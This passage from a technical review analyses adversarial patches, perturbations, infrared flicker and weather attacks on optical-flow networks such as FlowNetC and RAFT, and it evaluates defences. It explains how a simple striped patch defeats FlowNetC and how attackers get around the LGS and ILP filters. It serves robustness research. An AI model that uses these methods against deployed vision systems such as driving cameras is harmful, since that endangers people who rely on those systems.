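| Bypass | 25.95 | 28.36 |
| Correlation layer | 25.95 | 12.67 |

Replacing the features that enter the correlation layer is nearly equivalent to removing the attack, since almost everything later in the network depends on them, so the resulting error of 11.31 pixels serves as a baseline. Replacing only the correlation output lowers the error by 13.28 of a possible 14.64 pixels, or 91%. Replacing the bypass raises the error slightly, perhaps because the later layers then receive features from two different patches at once.

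Nearly all the damage thus passes through the correlation layer, but it might start earlier, with the early layers producing badly distorted features that the correlation layer passes on. To check, Schrodi and colleagues compared features from attacked and unattacked images using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is zero when two sets of samples have the same distribution.

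| Network | Distance before correlation | Distance after correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 0.246 | 3.331 |
| PWC-Net | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAFT | 0.158 | 0.003 |

In FlowNetC, the distance is more than 13 times as large after the correlation layer as before it. The two values are not strictly on the same scale, because the layer turns 256 features per location into 441 matching scores. The comparison with RAFT is more convincing. The patch changes RAFT's early features nearly as much as FlowNetC's, but the change almost disappears once RAFT has computed its matching scores.

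The activation maps from 2019 were probably accurate, since the effect of a patch does spread through FlowNetC's encoder and grow in its decoder. However, such maps show where activations are large, not which of them cause the error. Large activations late in a network may only pass on damage from an earlier layer. Schrodi and colleagues measured the dependence directly by overwriting the correlation output and leaving every later layer unchanged, which revealed a different cause from the one the activations had suggested. The same problem will arise with attribution maps, which also highlight parts of a computation without changing them.

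### The aperture problem

PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers but are much less vulnerable, so the layer alone cannot explain the failure. Schrodi and colleagues noticed that the optimised patches contain repeating patterns, and suspected the aperture problem, an old difficulty in motion estimation.

The classical aperture problem concerns a straight edge seen through a small hole. Suppose a long vertical edge moves 3 pixels to the right and 4 pixels down. Only the rightward motion is visible through the hole, because the edge looks the same after sliding along its own length. In general, only motion at right angles to the edge can be recovered. A larger hole that includes a corner would reveal the full motion. Repeating patterns cause a similar ambiguity, since a striped surface looks the same after moving by one full period.

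A row of pixels is enough to show how this affects matching scores. Let each pixel be bright (+1) or dark (−1), with nine pixels of stripes in the middle and five pixels of irregular background on each side:

$$\underbrace{+++--}_{\text{background}}\ \underbrace{+-+-+-+-+}_{\text{stripes}}\ \underbrace{++---}_{\text{background}}$$

Both frames contain this same row, so the true motion is zero. To find the motion of the middle pixel, we compute the dot product of a window around it in the first frame and a window shifted by some number of pixels in the second. A correlation layer does the same computation with learned features instead of raw pixels. Each matching pair of pixels adds 1 to the dot product, and each mismatched pair subtracts 1.

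A window three pixels wide contains (−1, 1, −1). After a shift of 2, it contains (−1, 1, −1) again, so the score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After a shift of 1, it contains (1, −1, 1), so the score is −3. A window 15 pixels wide covers all the stripes and three pixels of background on each side. After a shift of 2, ten pixel pairs agree and five disagree, so the score is 5.

| Shift | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
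|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 3 pixels | 3 | −3 | **3** | −3 | 3 |
| Window of 15 pixels | 5 | −7 | **15** | −7 | 5 |

The narrow window gives three equal peaks, at −2, 0 and 2, so the scores don't determine the true shift. The wide window gives one clear peak at the true shift, because the background matches fully only there.

Higher contrast makes the problem worse. If the stripes had values of 2 and −2, each peak for the narrow window would be 12 instead of 3. The false matches would then be stronger than correct matches in ordinary parts of the image. This may be why FlowNetC's error rises so steeply with the contrast of the stripes.

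In a network, the receptive field of the features plays the part of the window. FlowNetC has three layers before the correlation. The first has filters 7 pixels wide, and the other two have filters 5 wide. Each layer halves the resolution, so one step in the second layer's input equals 2 pixels of the image, and one step in the third layer's input equals 4. The receptive field is therefore

$$7 + 4 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 4 = 31 \text{ pixels}.$$

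A 31-pixel square fits inside a round patch 102 pixels wide, so any feature centred within about 29 pixels of the patch's middle depends only on the patch. For a location at the middle, 37 of the 441 candidate matches have their centres inside the patch. If the pattern repeats at suitable intervals, many of these can score about as high as the correct match.

RAFT's receptive field is 106 pixels wide at the correlation layer, and PWC-Net's is 631 pixels wide at its first and coarsest correlation layer. Both are wider than a 102-pixel patch, so every feature also takes in some of the surrounding scene. PWC-Net's later correlation layers work at finer levels with smaller receptive fields, but their short search range limits how far a false match can move the estimate. Schrodi and colleagues suspect that RAFT's all-to-all matching and its averaging of scores over neighbouring locations effectively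 widen its receptive field further.

The account also explains why the damage spreads far beyond the patch. The layers after FlowNetC's correlation layer interpret its scores, combining them over larger and larger areas. According to Schrodi and colleagues, the many strong but ambiguous scores from the patch outnumber the correct ones around it. This is consistent with the spreading activations in the Zero-Flow test, which would be a later stage of the same failure.

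An experiment without attacks also links receptive fields to the aperture problem. In *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?*, de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020) studied FlowNetS with methods that neuroscientists use on the visual cortex. They trained three versions that differed only in the filter size of the deepest layers, which gave receptive fields of 383, 255 and 191 pixels at the first flow estimate. They then tested each version on bars of different sizes moving diagonally by 64 pixels. Versions with larger receptive fields could handle larger bars, whose centres lie further from any edge that would reveal the motion. The decoder helped a little by extending the motion found at the edges towards the centre.

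This may partly explain why FlowNetS withstands patches. Its first estimate comes from features that each cover a 383-pixel square, and a 102-pixel patch fills less than 6% of that square. The layers after FlowNetC's correlation also cover large areas, but by then the network has already computed its matching scores from 31-pixel windows. De Jong and colleagues did not test adversarial patches, so this explanation is an inference.

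### A patch drawn by hand

If repetition causes the damage, an attacker should not need to optimise the patch. Schrodi and colleagues drew a round patch of thin, vertical black and white stripes and moved it across each KITTI image in the same way as the optimised patches. The table shows the EPE for 102-pixel patches, with the striped patch at its median and worst positions and the optimised patch at its worst position.

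| Network | No patch | Stripes, median | Stripes, worst | Optimised, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 | 52.66 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 | 12.40 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 | 17.35 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 23.28 | 27.46 | 27.47 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 | 18.08 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 | 8.48 |

The striped patch increases FlowNetC's error by 84% as much as the optimised patch does, and at 153 pixels the two have about the same effect (52.27 and 51.99). Someone without access to FlowNetC's weights or output can therefore attack it with a pattern that is easy to draw.

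At the median position, SpyNet, PWC-Net and RAFT have slightly lower error with the patch than without it. The reference flow under the patch is zero, so a network that correctly predicts no motion there has less error than it would on the harder area the patch covers.

For FlowNet2, the striped patch is far more harmful than the optimised one. It more than doubles the error at the worst position, although the median of 12.08 shows that it does little harm at most positions. The low figure for the optimised patch therefore reflects a weak attack more than a robust network. Some weakness to stripes is unsurprising because FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC.

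In their supplement, Schrodi and colleagues varied the stripes to see which properties affect FlowNetC. Thicker stripes did less damage, and horizontal and vertical stripes did more damage than diagonal ones. Other colour pairs, such as red and blue or green and violet, also worked, though some less well than black and white.

Not every repeating pattern makes an effective patch. Scheurer and colleagues made a 100-pixel checkerboard patch to trigger defences that look for sharp changes in brightness. It changed FlowNetC's flow outside the patch by only 1.19 pixels on average, compared with 73.74 for their optimised patch, even though a checkerboard repeats as regularly as stripes do. Its strongest repeating component runs diagonally, and diagonal stripes were the less harmful kind, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The size of the squares may also matter. To be effective,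 a self-similar patch must also produce strong features in FlowNetC's early layers, and the aperture account does not specify which patterns do.

### Giving FlowNetC a wider view

Schrodi and colleagues next changed the part of FlowNetC that they believed made it vulnerable. The original network has one layer at each of three resolution levels before the correlation. Their version, Robust FlowNetC, has four layers per level and uses 3-pixel filters in place of the 5-pixel ones. These changes increased the receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels.

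With the striped patch at the worst position, its error rises from 9.95 to 13.08 pixels for a 102-pixel patch and to 13.64 for a 153-pixel patch. The original's error reaches 46.12 and 52.27 pixels at the same two sizes. The distance between attacked and unattacked features also stays small, at 0.012 before the correlation layer and 0.007 after it.

A network can look robust because the optimisation fails to find a good patch, as the results for FlowNet2 show. The striped patch partly guards against this because it does not depend on gradients. The researchers also optimised more than 20 patches for each size, using several learning rates, and evaluated the three strongest. The worst-case error was 12.16 pixels for a 102-pixel patch. A loss that rewards the size of the error instead of its direction gave 12.54, so the cosine loss does not explain the result. A patch that moved with the scene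 reached 13.60, mainly because some patches near the border had left the image by the second frame.

Scheurer and colleagues later tested Robust FlowNetC independently with their own optimised patches. Its flow outside the patch changed by only 1.78 pixels.

However, the new network differs from the old one in its training as well as its receptive field. Schrodi and colleagues used RAFT's more modern training procedure, reasoning that a network that performs better overall should do better on a hard matching problem. The better training could explain some of the improvement.

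To separate the effects, they built variants with receptive fields of 19, 31, 47, 75, 87 and 103 pixels. The worst-case error under attack generally fell as the receptive field grew, but the two variants with 5-pixel filters, which had fields of 31 and 87 pixels, had higher errors than their neighbours. Filter size therefore seems to have its own effect.

The supplement describes another way to widen the receptive field, called dilation, which spaces out a filter's inputs so that it skips the pixels in between. Schrodi and colleagues tried dilation rates of up to 8 and found that FlowNetC became more robust but less accurate. At a rate of 8, its error was 18.81 pixels without a patch, 23.4 with an optimised 102-pixel patch at the worst position, and 23.32 with a patch of random noise. Nearly all the added error therefore came from covering part of the image, rather than from the adversarial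 pattern. Since dilation adds no layers, this result supports the receptive field as the cause of the vulnerability. Adding layers is still the better remedy, because it does not make the network less accurate.

### Giving RAFT a narrower view

In the reverse experiment, Schrodi and colleagues tried to make a robust network, RAFT, vulnerable. They replaced the layers before its correlation with those of the original FlowNetC, which reduced the receptive field from 106 to 31 pixels. In some versions, they removed RAFT's context encoder, a separate set of layers that passes features of the first frame directly to the update step. They kept the repeated updates and the comparison of all locations with each other. The table gives the EPE with the striped patch at the worst position.

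| Version of RAFT | No patch | 102 px | 153 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.86 | 8.69 | 8.96 |
| No context encoder | 6.88 | 10.09 | 11.31 |
| FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 10.50 | 11.60 |
| Both changes | 6.33 | 19.12 | 20.99 |

With both changes, RAFT's worst-case error for the larger patch rises from 8.96 to 20.99 pixels, although its accuracy without a patch barely changes. This version's median error with the 153-pixel patch is 9.37 pixels, so the patch also does harm at ordinary positions. Good accuracy on clean images therefore does not guarantee robustness, and an iterative network does not automatically correct ambiguous matches in later rounds.

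The 153-pixel patch adds 3.1 pixels to the original RAFT's error, 4.4 without the context encoder and 5.8 with FlowNetC's encoder, but 14.7 with both changes. A narrow receptive field before the correlation is therefore not enough to make RAFT fail badly. The context encoder apparently gives the update step enough information about the scene to discount many of the false matches, and the damage is severe only when the network lacks both the context encoder and the wider receptive field. Even then, the error stays well below FlowNetC's 52.27 pixels, so the rest of RAFT's design must offer some protection.

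### What remains at the worst position

A wide receptive field does not make a network immune. With the 102-pixel striped patch at the worst position, the error rises by 13% for SpyNet, 31% for Robust FlowNetC, 34% for PWC-Net, 40% for FlowNetS and 48% for RAFT. RAFT's percentage is the highest partly because its error without a patch is so low. Its error rises by 2.8 pixels, less than that of any other network listed.

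The worst position for a patch varies from image to image. Schrodi and colleagues mapped the error for each patch position and found that PWC-Net and RAFT could also be quite sensitive in places, especially in areas with large motion, such as fast-moving objects. They point out that an attacker with a printed patch could hardly exploit this, because they would have to know the worst position in each frame and place the patch exactly there. They also compare these errors to the local mistakes that flow networks make in difficult scenes without any attack. The best networks mostly treat a patch as another object in the scene. Scheurer and colleagues observed that these networks correctly estimate zero motion for a static patch, which keeps the flow around it intact.

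The size of the patch is another limit. The largest patch Schrodi and colleagues tried was a circle 153 pixels across, only just big enough to contain RAFT's receptive field, a 106-pixel square with a diagonal of 150 pixels. If the aperture account is right, a considerably larger patch should cause more ambiguity in RAFT, though it would also be easier to notice. A wide receptive field helps only because part of it lies outside the patch, so it does not protect against a perturbation that covers the whole frame.

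## Attacks on flow without a patch, and how robust current networks are

An attacker using a whole-image perturbation has to alter the digital frames between the camera and the network, and the strongest versions also require the network's weights. These perturbations are therefore less practical than a sticker, but they show how little the input has to change before the estimated motion becomes useless.

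### Producing a chosen flow field

Schrodi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a network output any chosen flow field. They attacked PWC-Net, RAFT and their own Robust FlowNetC, all of which had performed well under patch attacks.

The program starts with two clean frames and a target flow field. It repeatedly applies the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, each step shifts every colour value in both frames by 0.002 in the direction that brings the estimated flow closer to the target. No value may end up more than 0.02 from where it started, which is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

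The targets included the flow from a different KITTI scene and a flow field in the shape of the number 42, for which the attack took 100 steps. On ten randomly chosen frame pairs, the attacked flow was closer to the target than to the true flow, and a larger limit brought it closer still. Ten pairs is a small sample for the claim that an attacker can produce "virtually every desired flow", but other researchers have since obtained similar results with a stronger method.

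### The perturbation-constrained attack

Schmalfuss and colleagues pointed out that the sign method was designed for speed. It takes a fixed number of equal steps and stops when it might reach the limit, so it never searches for the best perturbation near that limit. They set up the attack as an optimisation problem instead. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the two frames, $\check f$ is the attacked flow and $f^{*}$ is the target, the problem is

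$$\min_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2}\ \mathrm{EPE}(\check f, f^{*}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|(\delta_1, \delta_2)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2IC},$$

where $I$ is the number of pixels in a frame and $C$ the number of colour channels. The altered frames must also contain only valid colours. The program adds a steep penalty to the loss whenever the perturbation exceeds the limit, and no penalty otherwise.

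The two frames contain $2IC$ colour values, so the limit caps the root mean square of the changes at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the typical change is half a percent of the colour range. Unlike the limit used by Schrodi and colleagues, this one doesn't cap the change to each value. An attacker who alters only 1% of the values may change each by $0.005/\sqrt{0.01} = 0.05$, or ten times $\varepsilon$.

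The main target was zero flow, where nothing in the scene appears to move. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the attack reduced the average length of RAFT's flow on the KITTI test frames from 32.37 to 3.54 pixels. It came closer to the target than the sign method on every network and at every perturbation size tested. With large perturbations, the sign method could push the flow about as far from its clean value as this attack did, but not towards the target.

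### Distance from the clean flow or from the truth

The measure of robustness that Schmalfuss and colleagues use, distance from the network's own clean flow, can rank networks in the opposite order to error against the true flow. Suppose the true flow at a pixel is (10, 0), and two networks respond to an attack as follows:

| Network | Clean flow | Attacked flow | Distance from clean flow | Error before | Error after |
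|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (6, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Network B is more robust by the first measure because the attack hardly changes its estimate. Network A is better by the second measure because its estimate under attack is still closer to the truth than B's, even though the attack makes B slightly more accurate.

Schmalfuss and colleagues preferred the first measure because the second mixes robustness with accuracy and the correct flow for altered frames is not always clear. However, a network that always outputs zero would be perfectly robust by their measure but useless, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy.

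### Accurate networks under attack

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared five networks on KITTI and Sintel using the zero-flow attack with $\varepsilon = 0.005$. RAFT and GMA, a successor to RAFT that handles hidden areas better, were the most accurate and the least robust. SpyNet was the least accurate and the most robust, while FlowNet2 and PWC-Net were in between. The researchers took this as a sign that flow networks trade robustness for accuracy.

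The choice of target complicates this ranking. An attack that reduces the flow exactly to zero moves each vector by its own length, so a network that estimates longer motion gets a worse score. The attack brought the flow close to zero on all five networks, leaving between 3.22 and 4.54 pixels when the program clipped colours to keep them valid. RAFT's flow had a length of 32.37 pixels before the attack and 3.54 after it, so it must have moved by at least 28.83 pixels. The measured distance was 29.31.

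SpyNet's clean flow on KITTI was probably about half as long as RAFT's. Under weaker perturbations, which changed either network's flow by only a few pixels, SpyNet's flow was still 14.19 pixels long and RAFT's was 28.53. If SpyNet's clean flow was around 16 pixels long, its score could hardly have exceeded 21, however fragile the network was. The KITTI ranking therefore partly reflects how much motion each network estimates. A better comparison needs an attack that doesn't come close to completely defeating any of the networks.

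### One perturbation for every frame

Universal perturbations, which have to work on frames they were not optimised for, provide such a comparison because they are much weaker.

Schrodi and colleagues found that faint universal perturbations increased the error only slightly. The error rose sharply only when the limit on the perturbation was well above 0.02, where people can easily see the change. The worst cases were frames with dark, uniform areas such as shadows, or with strong camera motion, which make matching difficult even without an attack. The perturbations for PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC contained repeating patterns, as expected from the aperture account. Schrodi and colleagues concluded that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the images.

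Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised universal perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ on training frames and applied them to test frames. The table shows how far, in pixels, each network's flow moved under the perturbation made for it.

| Network | KITTI | Sintel |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| SpyNet | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| PWC-Net | 2.99 | 3.38 |
| RAFT | 3.52 | 8.44 |
| GMA | 3.81 | 7.22 |

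The KITTI results support Schrodi and colleagues, who had used only KITTI. A perturbation that was not tailored to each frame pair moved RAFT's flow by 3.52 pixels, about an eighth as far as tailored perturbations did. The Sintel results are harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because even a perturbation optimised for FlowNet2, without access to RAFT's weights or the test frames, moved RAFT's flow by an average of 7.78 pixels. This average does not show whether the damage was widespread or came from a few scenes with fast motion.

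The evidence that accurate networks are less robust to perturbations is also stronger on Sintel than on KITTI. On Sintel, perturbations moved the flow of RAFT and GMA by at least 5.72 pixels and the flow of the other three networks by at most 3.38 pixels, regardless of which network the perturbation came from. On KITTI the differences are small, and SpyNet's flow may even have moved further than RAFT's relative to the length of the flow.

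The order is different against patches. A 102-pixel patch moved RAFT's flow by 0.76 pixels and GMA's by 0.95, less than for the other three networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues estimated that, by their measure, the patch changes a frame's colours by 0.4% to 4%, compared with 0.5% for the perturbation, so a smaller change to the image does not explain the patch's weak effect.

RAFT and GMA apparently respond to fine detail that the older networks ignore, which may explain the difference. Perturbations made for these two networks consist of fine patterns that have little effect on other types of network. On KITTI, RAFT's perturbation moved GMA's flow by 3.95 pixels but SpyNet's by only 0.46, while SpyNet's perturbation moved the flow of all five networks by at least 1.87 pixels. Fine detail probably helps RAFT and GMA match small structures accurately. A patch leaves this detail intact in most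 of the frame, but a perturbation alters it everywhere.

### Infrared light on a moving object

A physical attacker can't set every pixel, but doesn't necessarily need a visible patch. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026), Shen You and colleagues attached infrared lights to a moving object and varied their brightness between frames. People can't see the light, but many cameras record it. The flicker violates brightness constancy and is meant to make the object disappear from the flow field.

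The object was a plastic plate that moved along a track inside a dark box with adjustable lamps. A camera 30 to 120 centimetres away filmed it at 30 frames per second, and RAFT and PWC-Net estimated the flow. You et al. scored each flow field on a scale where 1 means blank. When RAFT repeated its update step 12 times, the score was 0.820 without the attack and 0.919 with it. The gap between the score and 1 therefore fell by 55%, from 0.180 to 0.081, so the attack hid much of the motion but not all.

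The attack worked best in moderate light. In bright light, the infrared contributed less to what the camera recorded, and in very dim light, the networks estimated motion poorly even without an attack. Distance had no consistent effect. As the plate's speed rose from 6 to 33 centimetres per second, RAFT's score under attack fell from 0.929 to 0.838. This drop does not necessarily mean that the attack weakened, because a faster plate produces more flow even when there is no attack, and the speed tests include no attack-free scores for comparison.

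These conditions are very different from those on a road. The top speed is about 1.2 km/h, the background never moves, and the researchers tuned and tested the lights in the same box. They did not measure end-point error, so their results can't be compared with those for patches or perturbations. They also did not test lights that flicker at random, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on choosing the brightness carefully.

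The paper presents the attack as a threat to surveillance and self-driving cars, but its experiments measure only the effect on the flow field, as do those by Ranjan, Schrodi, Schmalfuss and their colleagues. Whether a car would brake wrongly, or an action-recognition system would mislabel a gesture, depends on how the system uses the flow and what other information it has. Schmalfuss and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on action recognition by Anand and colleagues, but it is about a defence against patches.

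### Weather and image corruptions

Snow and rain visibly alter many parts of a frame. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) turned them into an attack by rendering particles in the 3D scene, so that each one moved plausibly from the first frame to the second, and optimising them to disrupt the estimated flow. This time the more accurate networks were also more robust, according to *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025).

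The RobustSpring benchmark applies 20 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, compression and weather, to the test frames of Spring, a set of computer-generated videos. It involves no attacker. Oei and colleagues tested nine flow networks, none trained on Spring, and measured how far each corruption moved the estimated flow from its value on the clean frames. The table gives some of their results, in pixels. SEA-RAFT and MS-RAFT+ are later versions of RAFT, while GMFlow and FlowFormer use transformers, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly.

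| Network | Error on clean frames | Average change | Median change | Gaussian noise | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 16.73 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 4.70 | 8.60 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 5.70 | 19.99 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 6.56 | 11.13 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 1.39 | 2.81 | 33.00 |
| SpyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 2.22 | 18.20 |
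| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 7.43 | 42.41 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 63.71 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 40.18 |

More accurate networks tend to be more robust on average, although the link is weak. SEA-RAFT is the most accurate and, on average, the most robust, but JPEG compression changed its flow by 4.02 pixels, more than any other network's.

The average depends heavily on the weather. Rain alone accounts for 38% of RAFT's average and 45% of FlowNet2's. Ranking by the median, which largely ignores such extremes, moves FlowNet2 from eighth place to third. The choice of error measure also affects the comparison, because GMFlow makes more errors than RAFT but smaller ones. GMFlow has the second-lowest average change, but its flow moved by more than one pixel at 41% of locations, compared with 20% for RAFT.

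Some of the change in rain may not be an error, because the drops do move and a network might be tracking them. To check, Oei and colleagues excluded the pixels that contained rain. The scores changed by at most 5%, even when this removed about 90% of the image. Most of the change therefore came from wrong estimates around the drops. These errors stayed close to the drops in the more accurate networks but spread into the background in the others.

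FlowNet2 withstands noise best, while RAFT and FlowFormer are among the most sensitive to it. Oei and colleagues link this to the results with adversarial perturbations, because accurate networks have to process fine detail, which both noise and adversarial perturbations alter. SEA-RAFT is an exception, since it is the most accurate network and also one of the least sensitive to noise.

The noise results also seem to apply to real video. Oei and colleagues compared each network's error on the noisiest tenth of the KITTI frames with its error on the rest. Networks that handled noise well on RobustSpring generally also handled it well on KITTI. FlowFormer did better on KITTI than expected, possibly because its training data included KITTI frames.

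### Training against perturbations and averaging them out

One way to defend a network is adversarial training, or training it on attacked images. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC on both clean and perturbed frames, computing new perturbations during training. All three became more robust, even against a stronger version of the attack not used in training.

Training with perturbations of up to 0.002 raised RAFT's EPE on clean frames from 5.47 to 5.96 pixels, while training with perturbations of up to 0.02 raised it to 10.15 pixels. Training on the weaker perturbations gave little protection against the stronger ones, so protecting RAFT against an attack at 0.02 nearly doubled its error on clean frames. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as small, except for Robust FlowNetC, but these results suggest that it was also large for RAFT. Some of RAFT's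 loss may come from the small training set of 194 frame pairs rather than from the method.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that needs no training. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels in various directions, computes the network's features for each shifted copy, realigns the features and averages them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way give 7 × 7 = 49 copies. The true features should agree across the copies, but the perturbation's effects should vary, because the attacker tuned it to one exact alignment of the image with the network's coarser feature grid. If these effects are uncorrelated across $N$ copies, averaging reduces their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or 7 for 49 copies.

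The improvement in flow was much smaller. Lao and colleagues applied the method to RAFT's feature extractor and attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and keeps the perturbation within the limit. The defence removed at most 29.2% of the error the attacks added. If an attack raised the error from 5 pixels to 15, that reduction would bring it down to about 12. Probably either the perturbation's effects on the copies are still partly correlated, or what remains after averaging is enough to cause false matches. Against snow and rain, which are not tuned to the network, the defence recovered only 7.5% and 3.7% of the lost accuracy.

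An attacker who knows about the averaging can optimise the perturbation against all the copies at once. Lao and colleagues tested such a defence-aware attack on an adversarially trained classifier of small images. The defence raised the classifier's accuracy under an ordinary attack from 48.22% to 56.08%, and the defence-aware attack lowered it to 53.58%, undoing about a third of the gain. This result may not carry over to flow, where a network matches features between two frames and an attacker can alter both. Lao and colleagues also note that flow defences have no standard benchmark, which makes it hard to compare their improvement with that from adversarial training.

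## Defences that find and remove patches before flow is estimated

A patch should be easier to remove than a perturbation of the whole image, because it occupies a single area and usually has much sharper contrast than the scene around it. A detect-and-remove defence searches the frame for such an area, covers it up and passes the repaired frame to the flow network, which doesn't need to be retrained or redesigned.

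By 2023, researchers had applied two of these defences to flow, and Scheurer and colleagues tested both on seven networks. By their measure of robustness, the defences helped only FlowNetC, the network most vulnerable to patches. For the other six, the estimated flow changed more under attack with a defence than without one, even when the attack was not designed to get around the defence.

### How the filters work

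Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) developed Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), a filter to protect image classifiers. It measures image gradients, the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. These are different from the network gradients that an attacker uses to optimise a patch. Optimised patches contain many abrupt changes of colour, so their image gradients are large.

LGS first computes the size of the gradient, $G$, at every pixel and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 within the frame:

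$$\bar G_{i,j} = \frac{G_{i,j} - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}.$$

It then divides the frame into overlapping blocks and flags all the pixels in any block whose average rescaled gradient exceeds a threshold. Scheurer and colleagues used blocks 16 pixels wide that overlap by 8, so most pixels belong to four blocks. They describe the blocks as voting on each pixel, but a single vote decides. If one block exceeds the threshold of 0.15, LGS flags the pixel even if the other three blocks are far below it. (Their formula adds up the gradients in a block, whereas Naseer and colleagues average them. An average is probably what they meant, because a sum over 256 pixels would exceed 0.15 almost everywhere.)

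Ordinary objects can exceed the threshold too. Suppose a narrow pole crosses a block from top to bottom, and each of its two edges produces gradients of 0.8 in a strip 2 pixels wide. If the rest of the block is uniform, the average gradient is 64 × 0.8 / 256 = 0.2, and LGS flags the block. A block with only one such edge has an average of 0.1 and is not flagged.

LGS darkens each flagged pixel according to its gradient. If $I$ is the pixel's original brightness, its new brightness is

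$$I' = I \cdot \big(1 - \min(1,\ b\,\bar G)\big).$$

The factor $b$ sets the strength of the filter. Naseer and colleagues used values up to 2.3. At 2.3, a flagged pixel turns black if its gradient is at least 0.43. Scheurer and colleagues used 15, which lowers this threshold to 0.07.

In their 2020 paper on action recognition, Anand and colleagues proposed Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP), a filter that leaves fewer black marks. It uses second derivatives, which measure how much the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels changes from one pair to the next. In a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the difference is always 10, so the second derivative is zero. In a row with values 10, 10, 90 and 90, the differences are 0, 80 and 0, so the second derivatives are 80 and −80. ILP therefore responds to abrupt edges but not to smooth shading.

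After the same block test, ILP checks the flagged pixels one by one and leaves those with small second derivatives unchanged. It fills in the others by inpainting, which spreads colours from the edge of a gap towards its centre. The result looks more natural than the output of LGS, but the original detail is still lost.

### Why LGS looked strong

On 50,000 photographs, a patch covering about 2% of the image reduced the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 from 75.61% to 11.00%. Under the strongest version of LGS that Naseer and colleagues tested, accuracy was 70.90% with the patch and 71.05% without it. The filter removed nearly all of the patch's effect but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.56 percentage points.

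They also tried an attack that took the filter into account. It succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images, compared with 88% without a defence. They concluded that LGS was "by far the most resistant" of the defences they compared, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats this claim. But according to Scheurer and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues had broken LGS for classifiers in 2020 with a better defence-aware attack.

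Before 2023, the evidence on flow was even weaker, because Anand and colleagues had tested LGS and ILP only against patches optimised without knowledge of the defence.

There was also reason to doubt that LGS, a filter made for classifiers, would suit flow. Naseer and colleagues argued that the areas it smooths contribute little to a classifier's answer. But a flow network has to match every part of the frame, and LGS removes the edges, corners and fine texture the network needs for this.

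### Attacks that account for the filter

To optimise a patch against a defended network, the attacker's program has to compute how each pixel of the patch affects the flow after the frame has passed through the filter. Some steps in the filter make this impossible. The output of a threshold is either 0 or 1, so a small change to the input usually has no effect. Clipping causes the same problem. If the darkening formula gave a pixel a brightness of −0.4, LGS would clip it to 0. A slight change to the patch might raise −0.4 to −0.39, but the pixel would still be black, so the program could not determine which way to adjust the patch. Scheurer and colleagues found that clipping caused most of this problem in LGS.

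A technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018 solved part of the problem. The program runs the real filter when it estimates the flow, but uses a differentiable stand-in when it computes the gradients. For the block test and the threshold, the stand-in passes values through unchanged. The gradient is still zero for pixels that LGS has clipped or ILP has painted over.

The optimisation therefore still gets no guidance for the parts of the patch that the filter removes. To keep the patch from triggering the filter, the researchers added a penalty for sharp changes in colour. If $P$ is the patch and $\mathcal L_{\cos}$ is the cosine loss of Ranjan and colleagues, the loss against LGS is

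$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\cos} + \alpha\,\|\nabla P\|, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-8}.$$

Against ILP, the penalty uses the patch's second derivatives instead. Naseer and colleagues' attack also skipped the filter in the backward pass, but they do not mention such a penalty. If they used none, that may be one reason the attack failed so often.

The attack's optimisation settings greatly affected the results. Scheurer and colleagues attacked FlowNetC, defended by ILP, with ten combinations of optimiser, step size and method of keeping colours valid. The average change in flow ranged from 3.17 pixels for the weakest combination to 57.46 for the strongest. A test using only the weakest combination would have made ILP look like a good defence for FlowNetC.

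### Results for seven networks

The researchers optimised 100-pixel patches on KITTI footage and evaluated them on the 200 annotated frame pairs. They first measured how the filters affect clean frames, and the table gives the EPE.

| Network | No defence | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 13.13 | 12.77 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 |
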